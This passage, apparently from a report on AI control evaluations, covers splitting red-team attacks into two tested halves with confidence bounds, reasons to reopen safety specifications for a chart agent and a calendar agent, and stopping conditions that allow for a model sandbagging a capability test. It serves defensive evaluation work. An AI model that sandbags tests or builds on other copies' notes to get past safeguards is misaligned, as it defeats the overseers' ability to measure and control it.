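If every attack has to pass through a recognisable halfway stage, the evaluator can test the two halves separately. The red team would make 30 attempts to reach that stage and another 30 to finish from a prepared version of it, with 50 tickets in each attempt. If all 60 failed, the evaluator could be at least 90% confident that each half succeeds at most about 10% of the time, and the whole attack therefore at most about 1%. This takes 3,000 tickets instead of 30,000, but it works only if the prepared stage is as favourable to the attacker as any it could reach by itself.

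The evaluator can also use these simulated weeks to measure diffuse harm by comparing the faults left at the end with those left after honest runs.

The developer should reopen the chart agent's specification if they add a network connection, store earlier answers for reuse, feed charts into later tasks or raise the limit of 20 actions. They should also repeat the marker test and check the network connection after every change to the surrounding software, to rule out the kind of misconfiguration that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. If even one isolation check fails, the developer should again give the red team memory between tasks.

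For the calendar agent, the main reasons to reopen the specification are new permissions, less human review, longer gaps between audits, and more copies sharing the same notes, since each copy could build on the others' work. A new model is a reason to reopen both specifications.

The calendar agent's safeguards might fail against the human plan but pass against the model's own plans. If the developer keeps using the agent while repairing the safeguards, it should set conditions for stopping. One condition could be that the model scores at least 23 out of 32 on a test like Rein's, which someone guessing would do only about 1% of the time. Because a sandbagging model could keep its score low, the developer should also set a fixed date for stopping.
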